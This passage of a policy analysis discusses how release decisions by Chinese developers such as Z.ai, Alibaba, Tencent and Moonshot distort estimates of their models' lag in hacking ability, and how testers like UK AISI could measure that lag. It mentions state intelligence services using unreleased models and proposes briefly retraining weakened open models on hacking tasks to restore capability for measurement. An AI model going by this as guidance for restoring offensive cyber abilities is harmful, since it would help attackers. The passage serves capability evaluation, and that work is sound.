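Chinese regulation could delay public releases without delaying the state's access. ChinaTalk described this possibility in July, in one of three scenarios about a fictional Z.ai model. In that scenario, ministries and state companies get the model first, officials spend months evaluating it because nobody wants to be responsible for releasing it, and the intelligence service uses it in the meantime. The lag measured from public releases would then grow by the length of the review, even though state hackers would have had the model from the start.

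### How the public series may end

In the same scenario, Z.ai eventually published a weakened open version and sold access to the full model. Other companies have since done parts of this. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of models before releasing them. If Z.ai does the same, GLM-5.3 could be the last model whose public lag is good evidence of what its developer can build.

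Testers would probably keep publishing the numbers, because they can always measure the best model available. But the numbers would show how much ability Chinese developers choose to release rather than how far behind those developers are.

Testers could make lag estimates less misleading by publishing separate ones for models as released, for weakened models briefly retrained on hacking tasks, and for closed Chinese models tested through their developers' services. Estimates from developers' services would be the least reliable, but leaving closed models out would be worse, because a country would then look weaker each time one of its companies stopped publishing model weights.

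Once the best models solve every task in its tests, UK AISI needs harder tasks, and it then has to run older closed models on them to find a match for each new foreign model. Companies can withdraw closed models, whereas open-weight models always remain available. Unless the institutes test today's closed models on the harder tasks while they still can, they may have nothing to compare with the foreign models of 2027.
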